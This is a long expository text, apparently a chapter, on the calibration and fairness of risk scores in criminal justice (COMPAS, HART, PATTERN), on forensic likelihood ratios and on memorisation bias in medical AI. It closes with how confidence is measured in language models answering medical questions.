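Custody officers made their own forecasts in 888 cases without seeing HART's. They rated 6.4% of suspects high risk, while HART rated 15.1% high risk, and they agreed with the tool in 56% of cases. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports preliminary findings that HART was slightly more accurate overall. But overall accuracy is a poor way to compare the two because it counts every error equally, and the force had deliberately chosen to weight errors differently.

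### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about unequal errors concerns COMPAS, the tool that reports deciles. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the US newsroom ProPublica, compared COMPAS scores with new arrests over two years for more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. They counted anyone in decile 5 or above as flagged:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
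|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those flagged (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two middle rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged.

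Northpointe, the maker, replied in Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan's *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016) with the comparison in the last row. Flagged defendants in both groups were about equally likely to have a new arrest. This is a weaker property than calibration because it compares the groups at only one cutoff, but it is still relevant to a judge, who needs to know what to expect from a person with a given score.

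Both sets of percentages come from the same counts, which contained a mistake. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that ProPublica had removed people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had no new arrest. Keeping those who had been rearrested raised the overall rate of new arrests from about 36% to 45%. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, but it lowers the rate of new arrests at each score. Anyone who used the published data to convert deciles into probabilities would have overestimated the risk for both groups.

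### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Suppose a tool gives only two scores, 20% and 60%, and both are perfectly calibrated in two groups of 1,000 people. The court treats everyone with a score of 60% as high risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 60%: reoffend / do not | 450 / 300 | 150 / 100 |
| Score of 20%: reoffend / do not | 50 / 200 | 150 / 600 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 50% | 30% |
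| False positive rate | 300/500 = 60% | 100/700 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 50/500 = 10% | 150/300 = 50% |

The scores are equally accurate in both groups, but the error rates are very different. More people in group A have a 60% risk, so the cutoff misclassifies more of them by chance.

The court could bring group A's false positive rate down to 14% by flagging only a random 179 of the 750 people in group A with a score of 60%. It would then treat people with the same accurate score differently. It would also miss 79% of the reoffenders in group A, compared with 50% in group B, so group A would now have the higher false negative rate instead of group B.

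Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the general relationship. Let p be the base rate, FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV the positive predictive value. The true positives make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

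If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher FPR, as long as the tool makes any false positives.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without a cutoff, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If the scores are calibrated within a group, their average equals the base rate. Let a be the average score of the people who reoffend and b that of the people who do not. Then

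p = p · a + (1 − p) · b, so b = (1 − a) · p/(1 − p)

Balanced errors would mean that a and b are the same in both groups. But if p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when a = 1 and b = 0, so the tool would have to give 100% to everyone who reoffends and 0% to everyone else.

A tool can be well calibrated and still have unequal error rates across groups. A judge who reads a score as a probability needs calibration, but a defendant who would never have reoffended has reason to care about the false positive rate, and better calibration will not resolve that concern.

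The theorem does not excuse every gap, though. PATTERN's results for men on the general scale, with "medium" and "high" counted as flagged, are unequal on every measure:

| | Recidivism | Positive predictive value | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 72% | 19% | 37% |
| Black | 50% | 66% | 41% | 23% |
| Hispanic | 42% | 66% | 23% | 39% |
| Native American | 72% | 83% | 41% | 25% |
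| Asian | 28% | 67% | 12% | 37% |

If Black men differed from white men only in their higher base rate, with the same predictive value and false negative rate, Chouldechova's formula would give them a false positive rate of about 25%. Their actual rate is 41%. In the COMPAS data, the same calculation gives 38%, compared with an actual rate of 45%, so base rates explain much more of the racial gap in false positive rates there.

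The same PATTERN score also corresponds to different rates of reoffending in different racial groups. At the same general score, Black men were on average 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to reoffend, and Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. At the same score on the violence scale, Black men were instead 4.9 points more likely than white men to have a violent arrest. GAO notes that overprediction for Black men and women on the general scale has worsened since earlier reports. Correcting the scores separately for each group would fix the averages, but the prison system would then be using race to decide who can leave early, which raises serious legal objections.

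### What arrest records miss

All these figures use arrests as a measure of offending, but some people commit offences without being caught, and police arrest others who have done nothing. Suppose 300 people in each of two groups of 1,000 commit an offence, and police arrest 180 of them in the first group, 120 in the second, and nobody else. A tool that is perfectly calibrated to arrests will give average scores of 18% and 12%. The first group will appear one and a half times as likely to offend, and nobody could detect the error by comparing the scores with arrest records.

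Even in HART's worst errors, the recorded outcome can be uncertain. In 108 of the 2013 cases, a suspect with a "low" forecast was later arrested for a serious offence. Urwin examined three of them. Police took no further action against two of the suspects, who had been arrested for rape and for sexual offences involving a child. A court acquitted the third, whom two votes had put in the low category, of arson and grievous bodily harm. None of the three has a conviction to support the label "serious offender", though three cases are too few to generalise from and a dropped investigation does not prove innocence.

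Police attention can also affect both a forecast's inputs and the outcome it predicts. One of HART's 34 inputs was the number of intelligence reports the force held on a suspect, regardless of their quality. Suspects with a "high" forecast had an average of 71 reports, and those with a "low" forecast had fewer than two. People whom officers watch closely will probably accumulate more reports and more arrests, so the reports may predict arrests better than they predict offending.

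Convictions are a possible alternative to arrests as the outcome measure. In 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure of reconviction for PATTERN, but GAO says it is too early to tell whether the data will be usable. Measuring reconviction would exclude arrests where prosecutors drop the case, but it would still miss undetected crime and would add any bias in charging and plea bargaining.

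Missed hearings can also go unrecorded, though they should be easier to count. Joy found a failure-to-appear rate of 11% among people facing felony charges in Vermont and thinks the real rate was probably higher. Incomplete records from other states may also have made the scores wrong, so the tool's poor results in Vermont may be partly due to missing data rather than poor prediction.

### When detention hides the outcome

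When a defendant is in jail, nobody can observe whether they would have missed a hearing or committed a crime if released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) call this "the selective labels problem" in a paper of that name.

Suppose a tool assigns each of 1,000 defendants a 40% risk of missing court or being arrested again if released. Judges detain 400 and release 600, of whom 180 miss court or have a new arrest. The observed rate is 30%, ten points below the predicted risk, but the score could still be accurate for the whole group because judges also have information that the tool lacks, such as a threat made in court. If the 400 detained defendants had a risk of 55%, releasing them would have added about 220 events, for a total of 400 in 1,000, which matches the score. Recalibrating the score to 30% would then mislead a court that planned to release more people.

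Researchers cannot tell from the data alone which account is true. The failure rate for all 1,000 defendants would be 18% if none of the detained defendants would have failed, and 58% if all of them would have. Researchers can narrow this range where courts assign cases to judges roughly at random. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, so researchers can observe their outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this to compare an algorithm with strict judges, but the method provides no information about defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains.

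PATTERN has less of this problem because its validation covers people who have left prison. However, the results describe their risk at release, not what they would have done if released two years earlier.

### Likelihood ratios in forensic evidence

A forensic likelihood ratio compares two explanations for a piece of evidence, for example that the suspect or someone else is speaking in a recording. To reach a probability, the court has to combine the ratio with the other evidence:

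odds after the voice evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

If the other evidence leaves the suspect as one of 1,001 equally likely speakers, the odds that the suspect is the speaker are 1 to 1,000 before the voice comparison. A likelihood ratio of 100 raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If the software had wrongly reported a ratio of 10,000, the calculated probability would be about 91%.

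If likelihood ratios are well calibrated, at most one in x comparisons between different people should produce a ratio of x or higher. A laboratory can test a claimed ratio of 1,000 by making several thousand such comparisons. DNA software often reports ratios in the billions, which would take an impractical number of comparisons to test, so trust in the largest values has to be based on the underlying statistical model.

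The usual summary measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which Brümmer and du Preez introduced in *Application-independent evaluation of speaker detection* (2006):

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-person comparisons + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-person comparisons]

Software that always reports a ratio of 1 provides no information and has a Cllr of 1, while perfect software has a Cllr of 0. The measure penalises confident mistakes. For two different people, a ratio of one million adds about 20 to the second average's sum, compared with 1 for a ratio of 1. Analysts can also separate the two sources of error by recalibrating the ratios on the test data with isotonic regression and calculating Cllr again. The new value is the loss from poor discrimination, and the decrease from the original value is the loss from poor calibration.

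An invented voice test, with 1,000 comparisons of each kind, shows a weakness:

| Software's result | Same person | Different people | Correct ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong match | 900 | 9 | 100 |
| Weak match | 100 | 991 | 0.10 |

With the correct ratios, Cllr is 0.28. If the software reports 10,000 instead of 100 for a strong match, Cllr rises only to 0.30, because just nine different-person comparisons incur the larger penalty and the 900 correct matches score slightly better. Yet the same error moved the suspect from 9% to 91%. A laboratory therefore needs to check the high ratios separately, as a hospital needs to check calibration near its treatment threshold.

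No general benchmark exists for a good log likelihood ratio cost (Cllr). *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 136 publications and found that Cllr values depended heavily on the type of evidence and the dataset, and that DNA researchers did not use the measure.

DNA validations more often examine the likelihood ratios that programs assign to known contributors and non-contributors to a mixed sample. *Internal validation of STRmix* (Bright, Richards and colleagues, 2018) combined 31 laboratories' tests of this widely used program, covering 2,825 mixtures of DNA from three to six people. The ratios became less informative, as they should, when a person had left little DNA or when the mixture had more contributors.

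Different programs can nevertheless disagree about the same sample. In *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021) ran STRmix and a rival, EuroForMix, on the same 428 DNA mixtures, and some of the resulting ratios differed by a factor of 1,000 or more. Two calibrated tools can give the same case different scores, so this does not prove that either program is miscalibrated, but a jury normally hears only one of the numbers. In a 2021 draft review, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology concluded that there was too little public data for outsiders to assess the reliability of DNA mixture interpretation.

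Voice comparison depends even more on the conditions of the recordings. Morrison and Enzinger organised a test, *Multi-laboratory evaluation of forensic voice comparison systems*, in which laboratories ran different systems on recordings that imitated those in one real case, a telephone call to a call centre and a police interview. Results from such a test apply to cases with similar recordings. A system calibrated on pairs of clear recordings could give badly wrong ratios when one recording is a noisy phone call, even if the speakers come from the same population.

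### People who are scored again

Police forces and prisons often assess the same people repeatedly, so a tool is likely to score people who were also in its training data. The evidence for this is strongest for HART. Its developers trained it on about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012, and Urwin tested it on events from 2013, counting repeat arrests of the same suspect separately. Suspects with a "high" forecast in 2013 had an average of 22 earlier custody events, the latest about six months before. Those with a "moderate" forecast had an average of 14, the latest about a year before. Many of these earlier arrests must have been in the training data.

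The 2013 test was therefore closer to real use than a test that leaves out all the people who contributed data. But it mixed contributors with newcomers, so it cannot show whether HART was more accurate for one group than the other.

The earlier accuracy estimate has a different problem. The developers checked each tree on records that had not been used to grow it, but they drew the records at random, so the tree could have been grown using another arrest of the same person. Saeb and colleagues warned about this leakage when data are split by record. It may partly explain why accuracy fell from 68.5% to 62.8% in the 2013 test, although recorded violence and sexual offences in Durham were also rising at the time.

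HART was also large enough to memorise parts of its training data. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports that HART's trees contained over 4.2 million decision points, about 40 for every custody event in that data. If a suspect's earlier arrest was followed by a serious offence, some branches might fit that history and push a later forecast towards "high". Most of HART's inputs already describe past offending, so the same history could count twice.

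The PSA, by contrast, uses nine factors drawn from about 750,000 cases. One person's record can hardly change the points, so memorisation is unlikely to matter. PATTERN also adds up points for a short list of items. Returning prisoners might still have a different risk from first-time prisoners with the same score, but the cause would be a gap in what the items measure, which would also affect people outside the training data.

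Retraining can increase overlap. *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, published by the campaign group Fair Trials, quotes a warning that arrests resulting from police attention become outcomes for later versions of the model. Durham stopped using HART in 2021, citing the resources needed to keep it up to date. No overlap figure appears to have been published for HART, PATTERN or the PSA, and the effect of overlap on their calibration has not been measured.

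## Experiments on patients whose past records trained the model

Researchers can measure how a returning patient's old records affect her score by training the same kind of model with and without those records. Ordinary hospital use does not provide this comparison. Knolle and colleagues made it on a large scale for a September 2026 preprint, which has not yet gone through peer review. They found that the model's prediction for a patient's new record shifts towards the state of health in that patient's training records, an effect they call memorisation bias.

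### Training with and without a patient's earlier records

The experiment used four collections of hospital records, three of them from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston:

| Collection | Records | Patients | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-ECG | 799,981 electrocardiograms | 161,332 | 15 findings, such as atrial fibrillation |
| MIMIC-CXR | 357,522 chest X-rays | 61,868 | 14 findings, such as pneumonia |
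| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency visits | 201,213 | Hospital admission and critical outcomes |
| HEEDB (Massachusetts General Hospital) | 10.5 million electrocardiograms | 1.8 million | 36 findings |

Knolle and colleagues set some patients aside for validation and testing, then split the remaining patients' records by date, using the earlier records for training and only the later ones for evaluation. A single cutoff date for all patients would have left too few later records with a new condition, so they chose a separate date for each patient. If atrial fibrillation first appeared on the fourth of a patient's five electrocardiograms, the first three would be available for training and the last two for evaluation. Patients whose recorded health never changed had no records in this evaluation.

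For each collection, the researchers trained 200 models, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients. They balanced the assignment so that every patient's earlier records went into exactly 100 training sets. Each later record therefore received 100 predictions from models trained on that patient's earlier records and 100 from models trained without them.

The preprint illustrates this with a woman who has three normal electrocardiograms in the training data and returns with a heart attack. If the models trained on her normal records consistently give the heart attack a lower probability than the models trained without them, her records must be the reason. Other patients' records also differ between training sets, but the effects of those differences largely average out over 100 models. Comparing only two models could not separate the effect of her records from the effect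 of other patients' records or from chance variation between training runs.

Knolle and colleagues compared the two groups of predictions with an energy test. It takes the average distance between a prediction from one group and a prediction from the other, doubles it, and subtracts the average distance within each group. Suppose each group had only two models. Those trained on the woman's records put the probability of the heart attack at 20% and 30%, and the others put it at 50% and 60%. The average distance between the groups is 30 points. The average within each group is 5 points, counting each prediction's zero distance from itself, so the result is 2 × 30 − 5 − 5 = 50. Two groups with the same distribution would give a result near zero. When a model predicts several findings at once, the test measures the distance between lists of probabilities.

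Testing tens of thousands of records would produce many false alarms, so the researchers adjusted the results to keep the expected share of false alarms among flagged records at 5% or less. They also repeated the test with the 200 models divided at random, regardless of which patients each had trained on. The repeated test flagged no records in any collection, which is good evidence that the differences came from the patients' own data.

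The energy test can flag a record because the predictions moved up, moved down or became more spread out, but it does not distinguish between these changes. The evidence that the predictions move towards past health therefore has to come from the accuracy results.

### How many predictions shifted

The emergency records allow a comparison of three types of model on the same patients:

| | Random forest | Neural network | Logistic regression |
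|---|---|---|---|
| Later records with a detected shift | 2.25% | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| Training records with a detected shift | 93.53% | 3.61% | 0.77% |
| Largest shift on a later record | 16.7 points | 10.2 points | 1.2 points |
| AUROC on held-out patients | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.825 |

A random forest averages the estimates of many decision trees. In this forest, the final branch of a tree could hold as few as four training records, so one patient's outcome could make up a quarter of that tree's estimate. Logistic regression fits one weight per input to all the records, so one patient's record can hardly change them.

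The forest had about 18 times as many flagged later records as the neural network, with almost the same AUROC. For this task, a developer could therefore have avoided most of the detected shifts by choosing the neural network instead of the forest. Logistic regression would have reduced the shifts further but lowered AUROC by about 0.01.

Most shifts were small, but some in the other collections exceeded 70 percentage points, which could turn a near-certain finding into an unlikely one. Statistical significance alone is weak evidence of clinical importance, because with 100 models in each group the test can also detect small, consistent shifts. For the 25 later records flagged for logistic regression, the shifts were at most 1.2 points, which would rarely change a decision.

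Shifts became rarer and weaker as more time passed between a patient's last training record and the new one. Even so, the test flagged some electrocardiograms from Massachusetts General Hospital recorded more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. These cases show that the effect can last for decades, but they give little idea of how often it does, because few patients in the data have such long follow-up.

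None of these percentages is an estimate for ordinary returning patients. Because of how the researchers divided the records, everyone in the evaluation had developed a new condition at some point, whereas many people return to hospital with no change in their health.

### New conditions and unchanged health

Knolle and colleagues turned the predictions into yes-or-no answers to see whether the shifts affected diagnoses. They set a threshold for each condition by maximising Youden's J on held-out patients, then compared the models trained with a patient's earlier records against those trained without them.

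When a patient returned with a condition absent from the training records, models trained on that patient's data had significantly lower sensitivity. When the patient's status for a condition had not changed, these models had significantly higher sensitivity and specificity. One would expect this pattern if predictions shifted towards the patient's past health. The woman with three normal electrocardiograms is more likely to have her heart attack missed, but less likely to get a false alarm if her heart is still healthy.

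The comparison covered only later records that the energy test had flagged, so it overstates the effect on returning patients as a whole. Suppose 1,000 patients return with a new condition and the test flags 20 of their records. If sensitivity among those 20 falls from 70% to 50%, the models miss four more cases. Sensitivity across all 1,000 patients would then fall by only 0.4 percentage points, assuming no effect on the other 980.

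The same 200 models were also used both to select the records and to measure the change in accuracy. Selecting records because their predictions differ tends to exaggerate the size of the difference. It is a less convincing explanation for why the predictions shifted away from the correct answer, since the energy test would have flagged shifts towards it just as readily.

The choice of threshold also affects how many diagnoses count as missed. For a condition found in 1% of records, choosing the threshold by Youden's J sets it near 1% if the scores are calibrated. A drop in a patient's score from 2% to 0.5% would then count as a missed diagnosis, although a doctor might not have acted on either score.

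Knolle and colleagues describe the number of missed diagnoses in their simulation as modest. They treat the results as evidence of the effect and its direction, not as an estimate of how often it would occur in practice. The simulation also included no doctors, so it could not show how many of the missed diagnoses a doctor would have caught.

### What this establishes about held-out calibration

Each patient's records were included in training sets at random. The shifts are therefore an effect of training on those records, not of contributors being sicker or healthier than other people. Field studies of returning patients could not easily rule out such health differences as the cause.

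The experiment also shows that an ordinary held-out test reveals little about the problem. On held-out patients, the 200 models for the Massachusetts General electrocardiograms had an average AUROC of 0.954, with a standard deviation of 0.002, so a hospital comparing any two would have seen nearly identical results. Yet for some people, the prediction for a later electrocardiogram depended on whether the model had trained on their earlier ones.

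The preprint does not report calibration error, so it is still unknown whether contributors' scores are wrong as probabilities. It does not measure r₁, the term for the frequency among contributors at a given score in the formula for the frequency in a mixed population. The effect on calibration depends on how many people with changed and unchanged health receive a particular score, and on how far their scores move.

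For the random forest in the emergency data, the published figures imply that the detected shifts changed the average score of returning contributors by less than 0.4 points, even if all the flagged records, 2.25% of the total, moved by the maximum of 16.7 points in the same direction. Shifts too small to detect could add to this. A change that small in the average would be hard to see on a calibration curve, even if a few patients had scores that were wrong by ten points or more. The limit does not apply to the X-ray and electrocardiogram collections, where the largest shifts were several times greater.

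Researchers could fill much of the gap with the same data, which are available for research, by checking the calibration of the two groups of models separately on the later records. They would need to divide the records at one fixed date, because the existing division was designed so that conditions appear for the first time in the later records. The observed frequencies would therefore differ from those of normal returning patients.

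### Larger models and underrepresented patients

An earlier workshop study, *Memorisation Bias* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2025), suggests that memorisation bias grows with model size. It used chest X-rays and cross-sectional scans of the retina. For a small proportion of contributors, predictions on later images differed significantly when their earlier images were in the training data. For the retinal scans, the number of contributors affected rose substantially as the model grew from 1.5 million to 80 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The larger models were also more accurate, so a developer who chose between them by held-out accuracy would have picked one that affected more contributors. The 2026 preprint did not test the effect of model size.

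In a membership inference attack, someone uses a model's output to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. The attack works because models often give slightly higher confidence scores on records they were trained on. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested such attacks on seven medical datasets. Averaged over all patients, the attacks did little better than guessing, but for a small group of patients they succeeded almost every time.

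Among skin images, the share of records that were almost certain to be identified rose from none with the smallest model to about one in ten with the largest. The largest model also used sharper images and had previously trained on millions of everyday photographs, so size alone may not explain the rise. The trend was the same for chest X-rays, although the attacks were less successful. The larger vision models were also less accurate at diagnosing from the X-rays, so the extra privacy risk brought no benefit.

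Patients from small groups in the training data were often overrepresented among the most vulnerable records. In the emergency records, the share of patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, was more than twice as high among the most vulnerable records as in the data overall. One explanation is that a model can learn a common pattern from thousands of similar patients but has to fit an unusual patient more individually.

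These privacy results concern the original training records, which usually show much stronger effects than later records. The results make it plausible that memorisation bias also affects some patients more than others, but the 2026 preprint contains no subgroup analysis.

### Why leakage studies give different results

Two 2026 studies of train–test leakage found much smaller effects than Saeb and colleagues did in their smartphone data.

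Yilmaz Gunes and Cifci (2026), in *Tumor-area mitosis proportion as an image-derived mitotic phenotype*, trained a model to find dividing cells in small patches of lung-tumour slides from 478 patients. The AUROC was 0.92 when patches from the same patient could fall into both the training and test sets, 0.89 when they split the data by patient, and 0.90 when they split it by slide. The last two figures should be close, since there were 512 slides and most patients had only one. The first split and the patient-level split also used different testing procedures, so patient overlap may not account for the whole difference between 0.92 and 0.89.

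In the second study, overlap made no clear difference. Katz, Dhankar and colleagues (2026), in *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, tested nine systems that looked for harmful drug effects in doctors' notes. They had divided the data by note, so 18 of the 217 test notes came from patients who also had notes in the training set. They removed those 18 and recalculated the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases that a system finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. The scores rose by between 0.5 and 2.0 percentage points, whereas they should have fallen if memorisation had inflated the results.

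Three of the nine systems had not trained on the notes, so they could not have memorised any patient. Their scores rose by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 1.2 for the six that had trained on them. The simplest explanation is that the 18 notes happened to be slightly harder than the rest. But with so few notes, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Katz and colleagues point out that one percentage point corresponds to about one note, and only two patients had notes describing a harmful drug effect in both sets.

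The type of outcome probably explains part of the variation between studies. Recognising a person helps a model most when the answer is the same in all of that person's records, as with an established diagnosis of Parkinson's disease. A tumour slide contains patches with and without dividing cells, so recognising the patient does not help the model tell which patches have them. The number of records per person also matters. Most patients in the drug study had only one note, so the model had little to memorise about each of them.

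A leakage study normally reports one average for all the overlapping records, so better results for patients whose health has not changed can hide new conditions that the model missed in others. The lung and drug studies measured ranking and classification, and a small difference in either does not rule out a change in calibration.

### Differential privacy

One way to reduce memorisation is to limit how much the model can learn from any one person. Differential privacy does this with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose two training sets, D and D′, are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of models it could produce,

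P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and ε, the privacy budget, sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 1, including the record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000. Smaller values therefore give stronger protection.

A neural network learns through many small updates to its parameters. At each step, the private version of the algorithm limits how much each record can influence the update, then adds random noise. A pattern shared by thousands of patients survives the noise, while one that appears in a single record is largely lost. Technical University of Munich's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), a press release on the *Nature* study, instead quotes one of the researchers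 as describing small changes to the training data that do not affect the model's calculations. This description suggests that the method has no drawbacks, but it did have some in the experiments.

Developers usually protect individual records because this is simpler. But a patient may have many similar records, and the guarantee weakens with each one. For a patient with k records, the factor becomes e^(kε), and the allowance for failure also grows. At ε = 1, the factor is 2.7 for one record, about 20 for three and about 22,000 for ten. The two electrocardiogram collections averaged between three and four training records per patient, so a method that hid any one record could still learn what a patient's records had in common. Patient-level protection treats all of a person's records as a single unit.

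Knolle and colleagues compared protection for individual records with protection for whole patients on both collections, using privacy budgets (ε) of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, where a smaller budget means stronger protection. With protection for individual records, they found shifts in a substantial share of later records even at the strongest setting, and some shifts exceeded 40 percentage points at the weaker settings. With protection for whole patients, the test flagged no later records in the Massachusetts General data at any budget. In the other collection, it flagged two at the weakest setting and none at the other three. In their privacy audit, they had also found that at ε = 1, attacks on some patients succeeded more often than the guarantee for a single record allowed.

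To implement patient-level protection, the researchers kept only each patient's latest training record. This may explain some of the advantage, because it removes the repetition that helps a model memorise someone. At a budget of 1,000, the mathematical guarantee is practically meaningless, because e¹⁰⁰⁰ has 435 digits. The near absence of shifts at that setting must therefore have another cause, such as the discarded repeats or the cap on each record's influence. Because computing power was limited, the researchers used models with 1.9 million parameters instead of 14 million, so the result may not hold for larger models.

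Both approaches reduced accuracy on held-out patients, and stronger protection reduced it further. Part of the loss with patient-level protection came from discarding about 70% of the training records. The researchers also tuned the training settings at only one budget. They expect that methods which keep several records per patient would recover some of the lost accuracy on large datasets. The privacy audit gives less reason for optimism about rare diseases, where a model may need to fit unusual records closely to be accurate.

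Strong patient-level protection would also make a calibration test on held-out patients more informative about patients whose records trained the model. If training on a patient's records can barely change the model, her score will have nearly the same distribution as if the developer had held her records out. Calibration measured on held-out patients with similar histories should then apply to her too. The preprint did not measure calibration under differential privacy, and a method that prevents memorisation can still produce a model that is badly calibrated for everyone.

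The guarantee depends on correctly identifying which records belong to the same patient. Someone registered twice under different numbers is counted as two patients and gets weaker protection. Relatives can also have similar inherited features, so one person's records may reveal something about another's.

### Finding and excluding contributors

A hospital could avoid memorisation bias by not using the tool on patients whose records trained the model. De-identification protects these patients' privacy but usually hides who they are, so it is hard to protect them from the model's errors. *Building an Ethical and Trustworthy Biomedical AI Ecosystem* explains that US health-privacy rules list 18 types of identifying information to remove from patient data.

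Knolle and colleagues consider using membership inference attacks to find contributors whose records a model has memorised. A hospital would have an advantage over most attackers because it already holds its patients' old records. But checking every patient individually takes a lot of computing, and anyone the attack misses stays unprotected. The attacks would probably miss many patients, since in the privacy audit they worked very well for some and hardly at all for most.

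An attack could also flag too many people, because it detects memorisation of old records, and most memorised records do not lead to a detectable shift later. In the emergency data, the random forest's predictions shifted for 94% of training records but only 2% of later ones. A hospital that excluded everyone whose old records showed an effect could exclude nearly all contributors to protect a small minority. An attack on a single model would find fewer cases than a comparison of 200 models, but it would still detect memorisation of old records rather than shifts in predictions for later ones.

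The alternative is the list of contributors described earlier, whose sensitivity depends on the tool. Ben Glocker, a computer scientist quoted by Ntumba in Imperial College London's account of the privacy audit, says that being on the list may reveal little if the model was trained on a broad population. If the model predicts how well cancer immunotherapy will work, being on the list would reveal that a person has had cancer.

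A hospital with such a list might still be able to use the tool for the patients on it. It could divide its patients at random into two halves, train one model on each, and score every returning patient with the model that was not trained on their records. This would work even if the training data covered the entire population, when excluding those patients would be impractical. Each model would have only half the data, and the hospital would have to test and calibrate both models and keep each patient in the same half whenever it retrained them. The 200 models in the preprint were also trained on random halves and still discriminated well, but Knolle and colleagues did not test this arrangement for treating patients.

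## Tests of language models on medical and legal questions

Developers train a sepsis model to produce a score. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead produces text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A hospital or law firm that wants to know how likely an answer is to be right must therefore choose a way to get a number from the model, and different methods can give very different numbers for the same answer.

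### Token probabilities, stated percentages and repeated answers

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, a developer can take the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 100%. If the letters have probabilities of 42%, 14%, 7% and 7%, with the remaining 30% spread over other tokens, the confidence score for A is 42/70, or 60%.

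Some companies don't give outsiders these probabilities. The probabilities also measure how likely the model is to write an answer, not how likely the answer is to be true. A correct diagnosis can have a low probability just because it can be worded in many ways. Written reasoning instead raises the probability. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, point out that once a model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was.

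A user can instead ask the model for a percentage. This works with any chatbot, and the number can cover the whole answer. But the model writes the number as it writes any other text, and models tend to round it as people do. In one of the tests by Michael and colleagues, six chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, and five "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, did so in 61%. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that the timing of the request determines what information the stated confidence can draw on. A percentage given before the reasoning can reflect only the question, while one given afterwards can also reflect the reasoning and the answer.

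Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and count how often the answers agree. If eight answers out of ten are "pneumonia", the score is 80%. This costs ten times as much as asking once. It measures how stable the answer is, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets 100%. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found this pattern in questions about medical images:

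| Model (billions of parameters) | Accuracy | Average agreement | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (2) | 78.6% | 97.4% | 0.607 |
| Qwen3-VL (8) | 78.6% | 98.4% | 0.560 |
| Qwen3-VL (32) | 80.3% | 100.0% | 0.500 |
| InternVL3 (38) | 82.5% | 87.1% | 0.695 |

The AUROC here measures how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The largest Qwen model gave the same answer each time on nearly every question, including the one-fifth it got wrong, so its agreement score could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

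### Medical questions and images

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two small open models on exam questions. Accuracy ranged from 31% to 56%, and the token probabilities were overconfident in both languages, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.242 and 0.486. Temperature scaling removed at least 82% of this calibration error. The corrected scores better reflected how often the models were right, but the correction did not make their answers more accurate. Even for the better model on English questions, a conformal set had to include 63% of the options to contain the right answer 90% of the time.

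Accurate models can also be poorly calibrated. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about patients' records. Llama-3.1-70B was right 95.7% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.123, while Llama-3.3-70B was right 95.0% of the time with an ECE of 0.039. Most of Llama-3.1-70B's calibration error must have been underconfidence. Confidence scores cannot exceed 100%, so a model that is wrong 4.3% of the time can be overconfident by at most 0.043 on average, and underconfidence must account for at least 0.080 of its ECE.

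This fits a wider pattern in which models are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions and found that stated confidence averaged 88%, while accuracy was 79%. To vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same, they created LifeEval, in which the model receives a person's sex and current age. It must then state the likely age at death and the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for each guess, so it does not have to be estimated from a group of similar answers.

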